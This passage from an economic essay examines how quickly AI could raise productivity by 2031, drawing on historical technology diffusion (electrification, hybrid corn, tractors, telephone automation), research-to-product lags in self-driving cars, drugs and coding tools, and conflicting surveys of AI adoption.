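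Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If computing takes up half of a project's time, AI that did the human half instantly would only double the laboratory's pace. Adding a million more AI researchers wouldn't help unless they chose better experiments or learned as much from smaller ones. Amodei accepts that returns diminish. He told Patel that raising the share of computers devoted to research from 50% to 70% would improve a model only slightly.

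In the transcript *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debates Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil calls the central idea in dispute a "software-only singularity". It assumes a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In this scenario, better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the loop runs long enough to yield something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years.

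Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, unless governments or companies slow it down substantially. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data would soon disappear.

METR's findings don't show which of them is right. Progress sped up without faster growth in computing, which suggests that a shortage of computers was not yet holding Anthropic back. But its stock of computers was still growing, so nobody has seen what happens when only the software improves. The pace also only doubled, which is much less than the twentyfold acceleration in Erdil's example.

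Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam, and robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. Someone planning for 2031 must therefore work with very different forecasts from two well-informed people who agree about most of what AI will be able to do next year.

### Better AI still has to reach its users

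Even Kokotajlo's scenario directly speeds up only the first of Amodei's two curves, AI capability. If an AI able to run a hospital's administration would have taken six more years to develop, doubling the pace cuts that to three. The AI is ready three years sooner, but the hospital's legal review, procurement and staff training take as long as before, except where the AI can do that work too. Patel noted in his reply to objections that information technology makes up only about 1% of the economy, so automating it would not raise output much by itself.

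Amodei concedes that medical advances can spread slowly. Companies needed about a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to most people, and polio persists in a few remote places decades after scientists developed a vaccine. He regards polio as the extreme case and expects most uses of AI to spread far more easily. Robots would take perhaps a year or two longer than software.

He also worries that growth could be very uneven, perhaps 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places closely connected to it, with little change elsewhere. This would happen if AI companies and their neighbours were the first to use each new model. A region that produces 2% of a country's output and grows by 50% in a year adds one percentage point to national growth, even if nobody elsewhere has changed how they work.

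## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, as electricity did. Economists have timed the spread of many earlier technologies, and their estimates range from about five years to fifty. The range is wide partly because they measured different things, such as how long half the firms in an industry took to start using a machine, or how long an invention took to reach another country.

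### Hybrid corn and industrial machines

Hybrid corn is a high-yielding seed that American farmers began planting in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its use in each state and smaller farming district. He described every curve with three numbers: its starting date, its slope and its ceiling. The ceiling, K, extends the adoption formula given earlier to technologies that never reach everybody:

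f(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))).

Some areas started planting hybrid corn late because nobody was selling seed that suited them. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region, and Griliches attributed the late starts to seed producers entering the more profitable areas first. Once farmers could buy the seed, they switched faster and more completely where it raised their profits more. Griliches (1960) found similar S-shaped adoption curves for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

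Hybrid corn resembles AI software in that farmers could plant it on the same land with the equipment they already had. The data also come close to measuring intensity of use. Sutch notes in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that they record the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, so a farmer who tried it in one field hardly affected the adoption curve.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve important innovations spread among firms in four industries. In his model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do, so the number of adopters follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve over time. The innovation spreads faster if it is more profitable and slower if it requires a larger investment.

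On average, half the firms in an industry had begun using an innovation after five to ten years, though many innovations took longer. If 1% of firms use it at the start, these times imply an r of 0.92 to 0.46, and adoption also takes roughly five to ten years to rise from 10% to 90%. But Mansfield counted a firm as soon as it began using the innovation, so these figures don't measure how fast the firm then replaced its old methods.

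### Crossing borders

Lags are much longer in international data. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. The average country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag covers only the time until a country starts using a technology, so most of the S curve within the country comes later.

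Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separated late arrival from light use. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that a technology's curve has much the same shape everywhere, apart from a shift in time and a shift in height. Use in country c is roughly

a × g(t − d),

where g is the common curve, d is the country's adoption lag and a is its intensity of use. A country with d = 20 and a = 0.5 uses half as much of the technology as the leading country did twenty years earlier.

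The blog post *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018) quotes an average lag of 42 years and an average intensity of use in non-Western countries of 47% of the Western level. Lags at the 90th percentile are ten times those at the 10th. Over two centuries, poor countries' lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but their intensity of use fell further behind, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018).

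Other studies find that technologies now cross borders faster. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How do new technologies diffuse* added newer digital and energy technologies, bringing the total to 31. It found that lags had declined, although the average was still 41 years. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences in use between countries shrank by an average of 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. These differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

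Some of this shortening may only reflect when the data end. If they stop in 2020, a technology invented in 1990 can't show a lag of more than 30 years, and countries that haven't adopted it yet may drop out of the average. Still, technologies probably do arrive faster now, and the 45-year lag may almost disappear for AI, which people use online. The difference in intensity matters more for a forecast for 2031, and the historical record on intensity is much less encouraging.

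Comin and colleagues also found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the data include how intensively people use them. A household either has electricity or doesn't, but it can keep buying more appliances. A logistic curve is therefore a reasonable rough model for the share of working hours in which people use AI, because that share can't exceed 100%, but a poor one for spending on AI.

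### Jobs that use new technologies

Even within the United States, hiring related to a new technology begins in a few places and takes around 50 years to disperse fully, according to *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2021). Kalyani and colleagues identified the technologies by searching patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors for phrases linked to them. Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the Northeast produced 56% of the technologies with the most economic impact. The early jobs mostly went to highly skilled people. Less skilled jobs followed and spread more widely, while the places that pioneered a technology kept many of its high-skill jobs for decades.

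The 50-year figure probably involves some extrapolation. The technologies date from 1976 or later and the labour market data end in 2019, according to a summary of the published version (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), so none could have been more than 43 years old. Hiring is also a poor measure of how widely a technology is used. A dentist in Nebraska may have used scheduling software for years without anybody in town having a job that involves developing it. The study is therefore better evidence for Amodei's worry that the gains from AI will be geographically uneven than for a 50-year delay in using AI.

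### How factories electrified

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for a long lag. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that someone in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his comparison that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's lamp and first power stations as people in 1990 were from the first microprocessor. At the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

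Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors had to replace. In a typical factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. If a shaft broke, all the machines in the room stopped. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

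Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first, owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. The change was often cheaper for small workshops, but large factories could still get power more cheaply from steam.

During the 1890s, engineers divided machines into groups and gave each group a shorter shaft with its own motor. At its works in Schenectady, New York, General Electric used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Owners could switch off the groups they didn't need, and typically burned 20–25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

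The big gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. Without overhead shafts, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work and use cranes to move materials between them. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey. In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

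Engineers thus knew about the main benefit about twenty years before it appeared in national figures. By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to get their own motors, but the older system, in which one motor drove a group of machines, still had vigorous defenders in 1926. A shoe factory in Maine kept its long shafts until 1962. Individual motors also cost more because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group.

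The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with the 1919 motor share from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). The productivity figures are indexed to 100 in 1879.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of power for machines | under 5% | 25% | just over 50% | 78% |
| Output per hour | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
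| Output per unit of capital | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose by about 25 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and again between 1919 and 1929, but output per hour rose by only 12% in the first decade and by 72% in the second. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year in the first decade and 5.3% a year in the second. Someone who predicted the spread of motors perfectly in 1919, but assumed that productivity would keep rising with it at the same rate as before, would have missed the surge in productivity.

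### Why productivity rose in the 1920s

David attributes most of the delay to existing factories that were still usable. Replacing a sound building full of steam-driven machinery was unprofitable even if a new electric factory would have been better. Adding motors to the old system meant paying for both, which helps explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories for many different industries and places.

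Several other things changed at about the same time. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper after 1914–17. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour. Strong investment also gave firms the chance to build new plants. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries.

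According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing. Continuous production and shift work are among the explanations for the rest. The effect was smaller across the whole economy than in factories, with TFP in the private economy rising by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. Electrification is therefore a precedent for a sudden rise in productivity after a long wait, but not for the double-digit growth that some people in the AI industry expect.

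Countries that electrified their factories later needed less time. Britain created a central electricity board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's factories had electrified more completely than America's by 1930. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never used steam, so a small motor let them go directly from hand looms to power looms. David and Wright argue that follower countries could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Later adopters of AI could also need less time if a few firms work out how to reorganise and others copy them.

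Faster adoption did not guarantee equal gains. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright suggest that American employers had more experience of adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines.

David still defended the comparison with computers a decade later. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he argued that such changes typically take "decades, rather than years" because they require new equipment, skills, organisations and rules. He used the term "technological presbyopia" for seeing a technology's distant future clearly but overlooking the obstacles just ahead. American productivity growth had picked up in the late 1990s, so his patience with computers looked justified.

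In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) compared computers and communications with steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860 and electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929. He found that computers and communications had already made a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995, and he thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. This suggests that a general-purpose technology can add to growth long before its largest effects arrive, even if nobody notices the addition in total growth.

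### Waiting for a better tractor

A technology can spread slowly even when nobody is slow to adapt. American farmers took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses with tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, found that a simple economic model with no resistance to change predicts about the same speed. Tractors kept getting better, so farmers gained by waiting. Horses also needed more labour than tractors, so they became relatively unprofitable only once farm wages had risen.

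By the same calculation, rapid progress in AI can delay large projects. Suppose reorganising a department around today's AI would cost a firm $1 million and save $400,000 a year, but next year's models will cut the cost to $500,000. Waiting a year loses $400,000 in savings but avoids $500,000 in costs, so the firm should wait, even though the project would pay for itself in two and a half years if it started now. Firms have much less reason to delay a monthly subscription that they can cancel.

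Early tractors also couldn't do all of a farm's work. Between 1917 and 1928, 96% of the tractors from the four main manufacturers had a fixed distance between their wheels. They could pull a plough but were unsuitable for weeding between rows of growing corn. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross found that tractors spread rapidly among the farms and tasks that suited them, but their range of uses then stopped growing until manufacturers developed more general machines.

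This is good historical support for Patel's view that missing abilities explain much of the delay with AI. It also makes AI's rapid spread in programming a poor guide to other occupations. If AI can't yet do the work those occupations require, adoption there may not have started, and it could be just as fast once it does.

### The slow automation of telephone exchanges

Organisational obstacles slowed the automation of telephone exchanges after the technology had been invented. Early exchanges employed operators to connect each call by hand, and operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century. Inventors developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing operators only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

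The inventor Almon Strowger offered his automatic telephone switch to the Bell System, AT&T's network of companies, but got no reply. According to the Richmond Fed, Bell's managers thought that operators provided a flexibility and intelligence that no machine could match. Automatic exchanges also made more work for customers, who had to dial numbers themselves. At first, Bell used automatic switches only as a stopgap in places too small to justify an operator.

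Automation later made economic sense in large cities, because connecting calls by hand becomes much harder as a network grows. An exchange with 100 subscribers can connect 4,950 different pairs of people, while one with 10,000 can connect about 50 million. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and spread as the equipment improved and the areas it served grew. But operators' work was connected to nearly everything else AT&T did, so the company had to adapt both itself and the technology before it could begin automating. *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that AT&T mechanised more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940.

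AT&T's experience strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since connecting a call is a much narrower task than most office jobs. It is still a somewhat unfair comparison for AI, because AT&T had to install expensive switches in thousands of buildings and faced little competition. A firm that automates its customer service with AI also has to change its procedures, but it doesn't have to rebuild the telephone network, and its customers can go to a competitor if it is slow.

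### When to start counting

The lag in factory electrification depends heavily on the starting date. Motors provided half of factory power by about 1919, which was 38 years after Edison's central power stations of 1881, 34 years after the first reliable motors above one horsepower, and only five years after electricity prices began to fall sharply in 1914. Counting from 1881 measures how long it took to develop a good, cheap system, while counting from 1914 measures how fast firms responded once they had one.

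The length of AI's lag also depends on where the count starts. By the end of 2031, 14 years will have passed since researchers published the transformer, and nine since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the count should start when an agent can do most of a particular job reliably and cheaply, it has only just begun for some jobs and has not yet begun for others. A comparison with electric motors would be misleading if it counted from the invention of one technology but from the arrival of cheap, practical use for the other.

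Early use of AI has grown quickly compared with early use of electric motors in factories. In 1889, four years after the first reliable motors of useful size, electric motors supplied about 0.3% of the power that drove American factory machines. By Narayanan's estimate, generative AI had reached 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours within about three years of ChatGPT's release. One figure measures power and the other measures time, and people can use a chatbot for an hour without saving much time. But the difference is large enough that electricity's first two decades are a poor guide to how fast people will take up AI.

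### How far the old lags apply to AI

All these studies examine technologies that succeeded. Grübler points out that people ignore the overwhelming majority of inventions, and that several hundred major innovations typically took about 15 to 40 years to go from invention to innovation. Leaving out failures makes diffusion look more certain than it is. AI as a whole will not disappear, but a particular use of it might, or might level off early, as nuclear power did. The choice of technologies can also make diffusion look slower than usual, because historians write about power systems and railways more often than about small improvements that everyone adopted within two years.

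Because AI software needs little new equipment, firms don't have to wait for a building to wear out before they adopt it. But David saw a difference between computers and motors that could slow adoption. Steam engines eventually wore out, which forced owners to decide what to install next, but a company's records and procedures don't wear out, so nothing forces the company to redesign them. An insurer, for example, can keep running its claims department on forty-year-old rules.

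A reasonable estimate is that a technology delivered over existing networks takes five to ten years to be used by half of firms for work that fits their present organisation. This is Mansfield's range for industrial equipment, so software could well spread faster. If firms must reorganise the work, it is more likely to take ten to twenty years for half of them to use the technology. AT&T took about twenty years to mechanise half its network, while British factories caught up with American ones in little more than a decade after 1926. Both ranges start when the technology is good and cheap enough for the work. The figures of 40 to 50 years in the international studies and in Kalyani and colleagues' work mostly measure something else.

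Neither range is a firm limit. If AI agents become good at integrating AI into firms, even reorganisation might take less than ten years. The table shows the share of work that firms would have reorganised around AI by the end of 2031, depending on how fast that share grows and when it reached 1%. It assumes the share follows a logistic curve.

| Time from 1% to half | Share in 2031 if it reached 1% at the end of 2023 | Share in 2031 if it reached 1% at the end of 2026 |
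|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 94% | 50% |
| 10 years | 29% | 9% |
| 20 years | 6% | 3% |

At the ten-year speed, moving the start by three years changes the result for 2031 by a factor of three.

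## How long research results take to become working products

Firms can't adopt a technology until someone sells a working version. Turning a research result into that first working product can take longer than adoption itself. Researchers' estimates of how long it takes range from three years to more than forty, mostly because they chose different start and end points.

### What the clocks measure

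In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, Adams (1990) compared the growth of academic science with productivity in manufacturing industries and found that research raised an industry's productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology (applied subjects such as engineering) and about 30 for science that reached one industry by way of another. Productivity rises only after firms start using a new product or method, so these figures include part of the diffusion lag.

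News of a result spreads much faster. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan found from citations that science takes about three years to pass between universities and firms. People in industry could therefore have read about most results long before the results affected productivity. Adams concluded that finding a use for an idea and letting it mature takes far longer than developing the product. AI that can search the whole scientific literature might shorten this stage considerably, so there is good reason not to treat 20 years as fixed.

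Mansfield, who had measured how quickly industrial machines spread, later found an average of seven years between academic research and the sale of products that depended on it. But he considered only research from the 15 years before each product went on sale, so his data excluded any lag longer than 15 years.

In medicine, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) studied treatments for which at least one study claiming a benefit had received 1,000 citations. They measured the time from the first publication or patent on how to make each treatment to the highly cited study. The median lag was 24 years, and half of the treatments fell between 14 and 44, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The lag was 17 years for treatments whose benefits held up and 44 for those that later studies contradicted or weakened. Vitamin E, for example, had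 been available for decades before researchers claimed in the 1990s that it greatly improved survival. For such treatments, the lag measures how long an old substance had existed before someone made an exaggerated claim about it, so 17 years is the better guide to development time.

Medical research is also usually said to take 17 years to reach patients. Several studies arrived at this number, but they measured different things. One followed chains of publications about the care of newborn babies. Another gave 17 years as the upper end of the range from discovering a drug to selling it. A third added up lags from separate studies of single stages, and one stage had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, so the total could just as well have been 23. The lag greatly affects the value of research. For British research on heart disease, the implied yearly return in better health falls from 13% with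 a lag of 10 years to 6% with a lag of 25.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research appears | An industry's productivity rises | About 20 years |
| A scientific paper appears | Another university or a firm cites it | About 3 years |
| Academic research | A company sells a product that depends on it | 7 years |
| First publication or patent on a treatment | First famous study claiming that it works | 24 years |

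Like the studies of diffusion, these studies work backwards from successes, so they leave out discoveries that never became products. Of 101 very promising discoveries published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003, and only one of those was widely used.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2017 results, which connected patents to research articles through chains of citations, seem much more encouraging. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their finding that 80% of cited research articles link forward to a later patent and 61% of patents link back to an article. But a chain can run through several other papers, and a patented invention may never be sold. Because they traced research only as far as patents, the 80% figure is compatible with very few discoveries reaching the market.

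### Self-driving cars

In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best one drove about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and six completed a course through mock city streets with other traffic in November 2007. Google hired some of the engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which later became the company Waymo.

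California let Waymo test cars with nobody inside in 2018, but only in parts of five towns near Google's headquarters, as Automotive Fleet reported. Waymo began selling rides in Phoenix that December, mostly with an employee in the driver's seat, and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. Paid driverless rides became available throughout San Francisco in 2023 and on freeways in November 2025. The public waited 13 years after the city-street race for a driverless taxi in one metropolitan area, and 18 years for one that used the freeway.

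Checking that a car is safe took up much of this time. California's 2026 rules require a company to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). These distances are far too short to measure safety. Human drivers have about 4 reportable crashes per million miles, so a car that crashed twice as often would still have a two-in-three chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. Deaths are much rarer, and American drivers cause roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. After n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile, so a company would have to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo reached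 that distance only in 2026.

Rates of less serious crashes can be compared sooner, and the comparison favors Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied four cities from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), but it did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The independent IIHS data end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so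 they are of little use for judging its safety on freeways.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. The company must now prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Good average performance was not enough for the DMV, because the cars kept making the same mistake in an unusual situation. Waymo also restricted freeway rides in other states, so California's decision slowed the service across the country.

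Waymo is nevertheless growing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Some of the costs of running a taxi remain without a driver. Nearly 48% of the miles from July to September had no rider on board, and Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides.

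At an assumed fare of $20, rides at September's pace would bring in about $370 million a year, or 0.01% of California's output. If rides kept growing by 50% a year, that share would reach 0.07% by late 2031, more than 25 years after the desert races.

Regulation explains little of this delay, since permission took months and the technology took more than a decade. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved the company's latest expansion on November 21, 2025. Waymo applied to the state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), two months later, and CPUC (2026) approved the expansion on August 14. Most of Waymo's competitors never got that far. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies that may test with a driver and six that have received permission to test without one. Only three have ever received a permit to deploy driverless cars, and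 Cruise lost its permit.

### Drug discovery

In November 2020, AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that fits it. DeepMind released the program and a database of predictions in July 2021, and more than two million people had used them by the time two of AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold spread within months as a research tool because it was free, scientists could use it online, and a wrong prediction usually led to nothing worse than a failed experiment.

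Medicines are different because a molecule designed quickly may still not work in the body. In early 2020, Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that AI had helped them design a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder in under a year, when four and a half years was typical. They started testing it in people, but Sumitomo dropped it after the first trial.

Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The table uses the company's own dates, and its last row uses the lead investigator's estimate that approval will take three to four years if the trial goes well.

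| Step | When | What AI has shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the drug | 2019 to early 2021 | Most of it |
| Tests before human trials | 2021 | Little |
| Phase 1, mainly for safety | From early 2022 | Little |
| Phase 2, on 71 patients | Mid-2023 to late 2024 | Little |
| Preparing the large trial | Late 2024 to September 2026 | Little |
| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | Little so far |

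Rentosertib would need about seven and a half to eight and a half years to get from its first full human trial to approval, compared with an average of seven and a half years for American drugs in the 1980s and 1990s. AI appears to have saved years of work before that trial, but it does not appear to have shortened the time from the trial to approval.

The Phase 2 trial was promising. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and treatments for chronic diseases need to be tested for much longer.

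Better drugs could make trials smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, a trial needs roughly

16 × (σ / δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average benefit and σ measures how much patients vary. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs only a quarter as many patients, which would speed up recruitment. It wouldn't make scar tissue form any faster in the placebo group, so doctors would still have to wait to see the difference.

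Some trials can be very quick. BioNTech and Pfizer took less than a year in 2020 to go from designing a Covid vaccine to having it authorised. Infections were so common that a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers produced a clear result within months, and the companies started manufacturing before they had that result. Governments could apply some of these methods to other diseases, but trials for most diseases take longer.

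### Coding tools

OpenAI introduced Codex, a model that writes programs, in the summer of 2021. Its first attempts solved only 29% of a set of short programming problems. GitHub was already offering selected programmers an assistant based on Codex, and began selling the assistant to the public in June 2022. Later coding agents became widely available faster. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and a full version three months later, and within a year large banks were adopting it.

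A coding tool that was wrong most of the time could still be worth paying for, because programmers could test each suggestion and undo it. Human drivers go about 250,000 miles between reportable crashes, so a self-driving car that made a serious mistake once every thousand miles would be unsellable.

Even in programming, the lag depends on what the code is for. A shop's website can go live the afternoon it is written, but software that controls an aircraft has to be certified first, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

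### What predicts a short lag

Coding tools had advantages over cars and drugs. Users could check the results easily, and a mistake usually did little harm. Developers didn't need a physical trial or a licence, and they could reach customers over the internet through programs those customers already used.

Three cases can't show how much each advantage matters, since coding tools have nearly all of them and cars and drugs have very few, but comparisons within the cases help. Drug companies can sell through existing pharmacies, but development is still slow. Regulators' decisions also account for less of the delay than people often assume. In the American drug figures, about six of the seven and a half years passed before the company applied for approval, although the rules affect the length of those six years because companies design their trials to satisfy the regulator. The best predictor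 of a long lag seems to be the need to test something in the physical world when a mistake could injure someone.

| | Checking | Harm from a mistake | Physical trial | Licence | Way to reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Cheap | Usually small | None | None | Exists |
| Self-driving cars | Very expensive | Large | Years | Needed | Needs fleets of cars |
| New drugs | Very expensive | Large | Years | Needed | Exists |
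| Mathematical proofs | Cheap, if a computer can do it | Small | None | None | Exists |
| Protein designs | Cheap at first | Small in the laboratory | Depends on use | Depends on use | Exists |
| AI prescribing | Needs doctors at first | Depends on the drug | Months | Needed | Exists |

Mathematical proofs rank highest on the list, yet the Navier–Stokes result has had no economic effect. The list predicts how fast a result can become usable, but someone must also want to use it. Proofs could matter economically by 2031 through software. An AI that writes computer-checked proofs can also prove that a program meets its specification, which would be valuable to banks, chipmakers and anyone worried about hackers. People would still have to write the specification, and a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

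General-purpose AI models can now design proteins that attach to chosen targets, as OpenAI reported in November 2026. A laboratory can use these models even if most of the designs fail. If one design in ten attaches to its target and the results are independent, testing 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that does. Companies could sell such proteins as laboratory supplies or industrial enzymes well before 2031. A protein drug designed now would need perhaps a year of preparation and then the usual clinical trials, so at the historical pace it would reach patients around 2035.

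The economic effect of AI-designed drugs by 2031 therefore depends on the few already in late trials, such as rentosertib. Even a drug with American sales of $4 billion a year would add only about 0.01% to a $30 trillion economy, though it could matter enormously to patients.

Utah regulators are trying to shorten the lag for AI that prescribes existing drugs. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that the state had let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without the patient seeing a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications in Utah.

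Utah's method resembles the way California let Waymo remove its drivers, but it can go much faster because acne creams rarely do serious harm. Treating 500 patients without a serious injury would show only that the risk is probably below 0.6%. That risk may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be far too high for a blood thinner. The method could therefore spread quickly to other states for renewals and minor complaints, but much more slowly for dangerous drugs.

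Suppose AI handled 500 million prescription renewals a year by 2031, and each saved a doctor three minutes. That would free 25 million hours a year, the annual working time of about 12,500 doctors, or a little over 1% of US doctors. Patients would notice the convenience, but the effect on national productivity would be tiny.

Using AI for office work that resembles coding could have a much larger effect by 2031. A bookkeeper can check an AI's entries against bank statements and correct them before the accounts are final. A company's staff can read AI-drafted replies to customers before sending them. Neither use needs a clinical trial or a new fleet of vehicles, so improvements in AI can reach these workers within months, though that doesn't determine how much they will use it.

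## How widely and how intensively AI is used

In late 2025 the US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the share at 78%. A forecaster would expect years of further adoption based on the first figure, but very little based on the second. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the two surveys with a third, in which 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

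### Why the surveys disagree

The Census Bureau weights every firm equally, so a family restaurant counts as much as Walmart. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, so its 78% is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, whether or not those workers use it themselves.

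Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count probably cause most of the gap. But the Census Bureau has since weighted its figure by employment and got 32%, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which a manager might not apply to an email written with ChatGPT. When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the rate for manufacturers rose to about two and a half times its previous level. The European Union's statistical office instead gives firms a list of eight technologies, including speech recognition and text mining, which probably reminds people of tools they had forgotten or didn't think of as AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated from the European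 answers that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. The Census Bureau found only 17% that November with its broader question. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but a similar gap remains when the American figures exclude them too.

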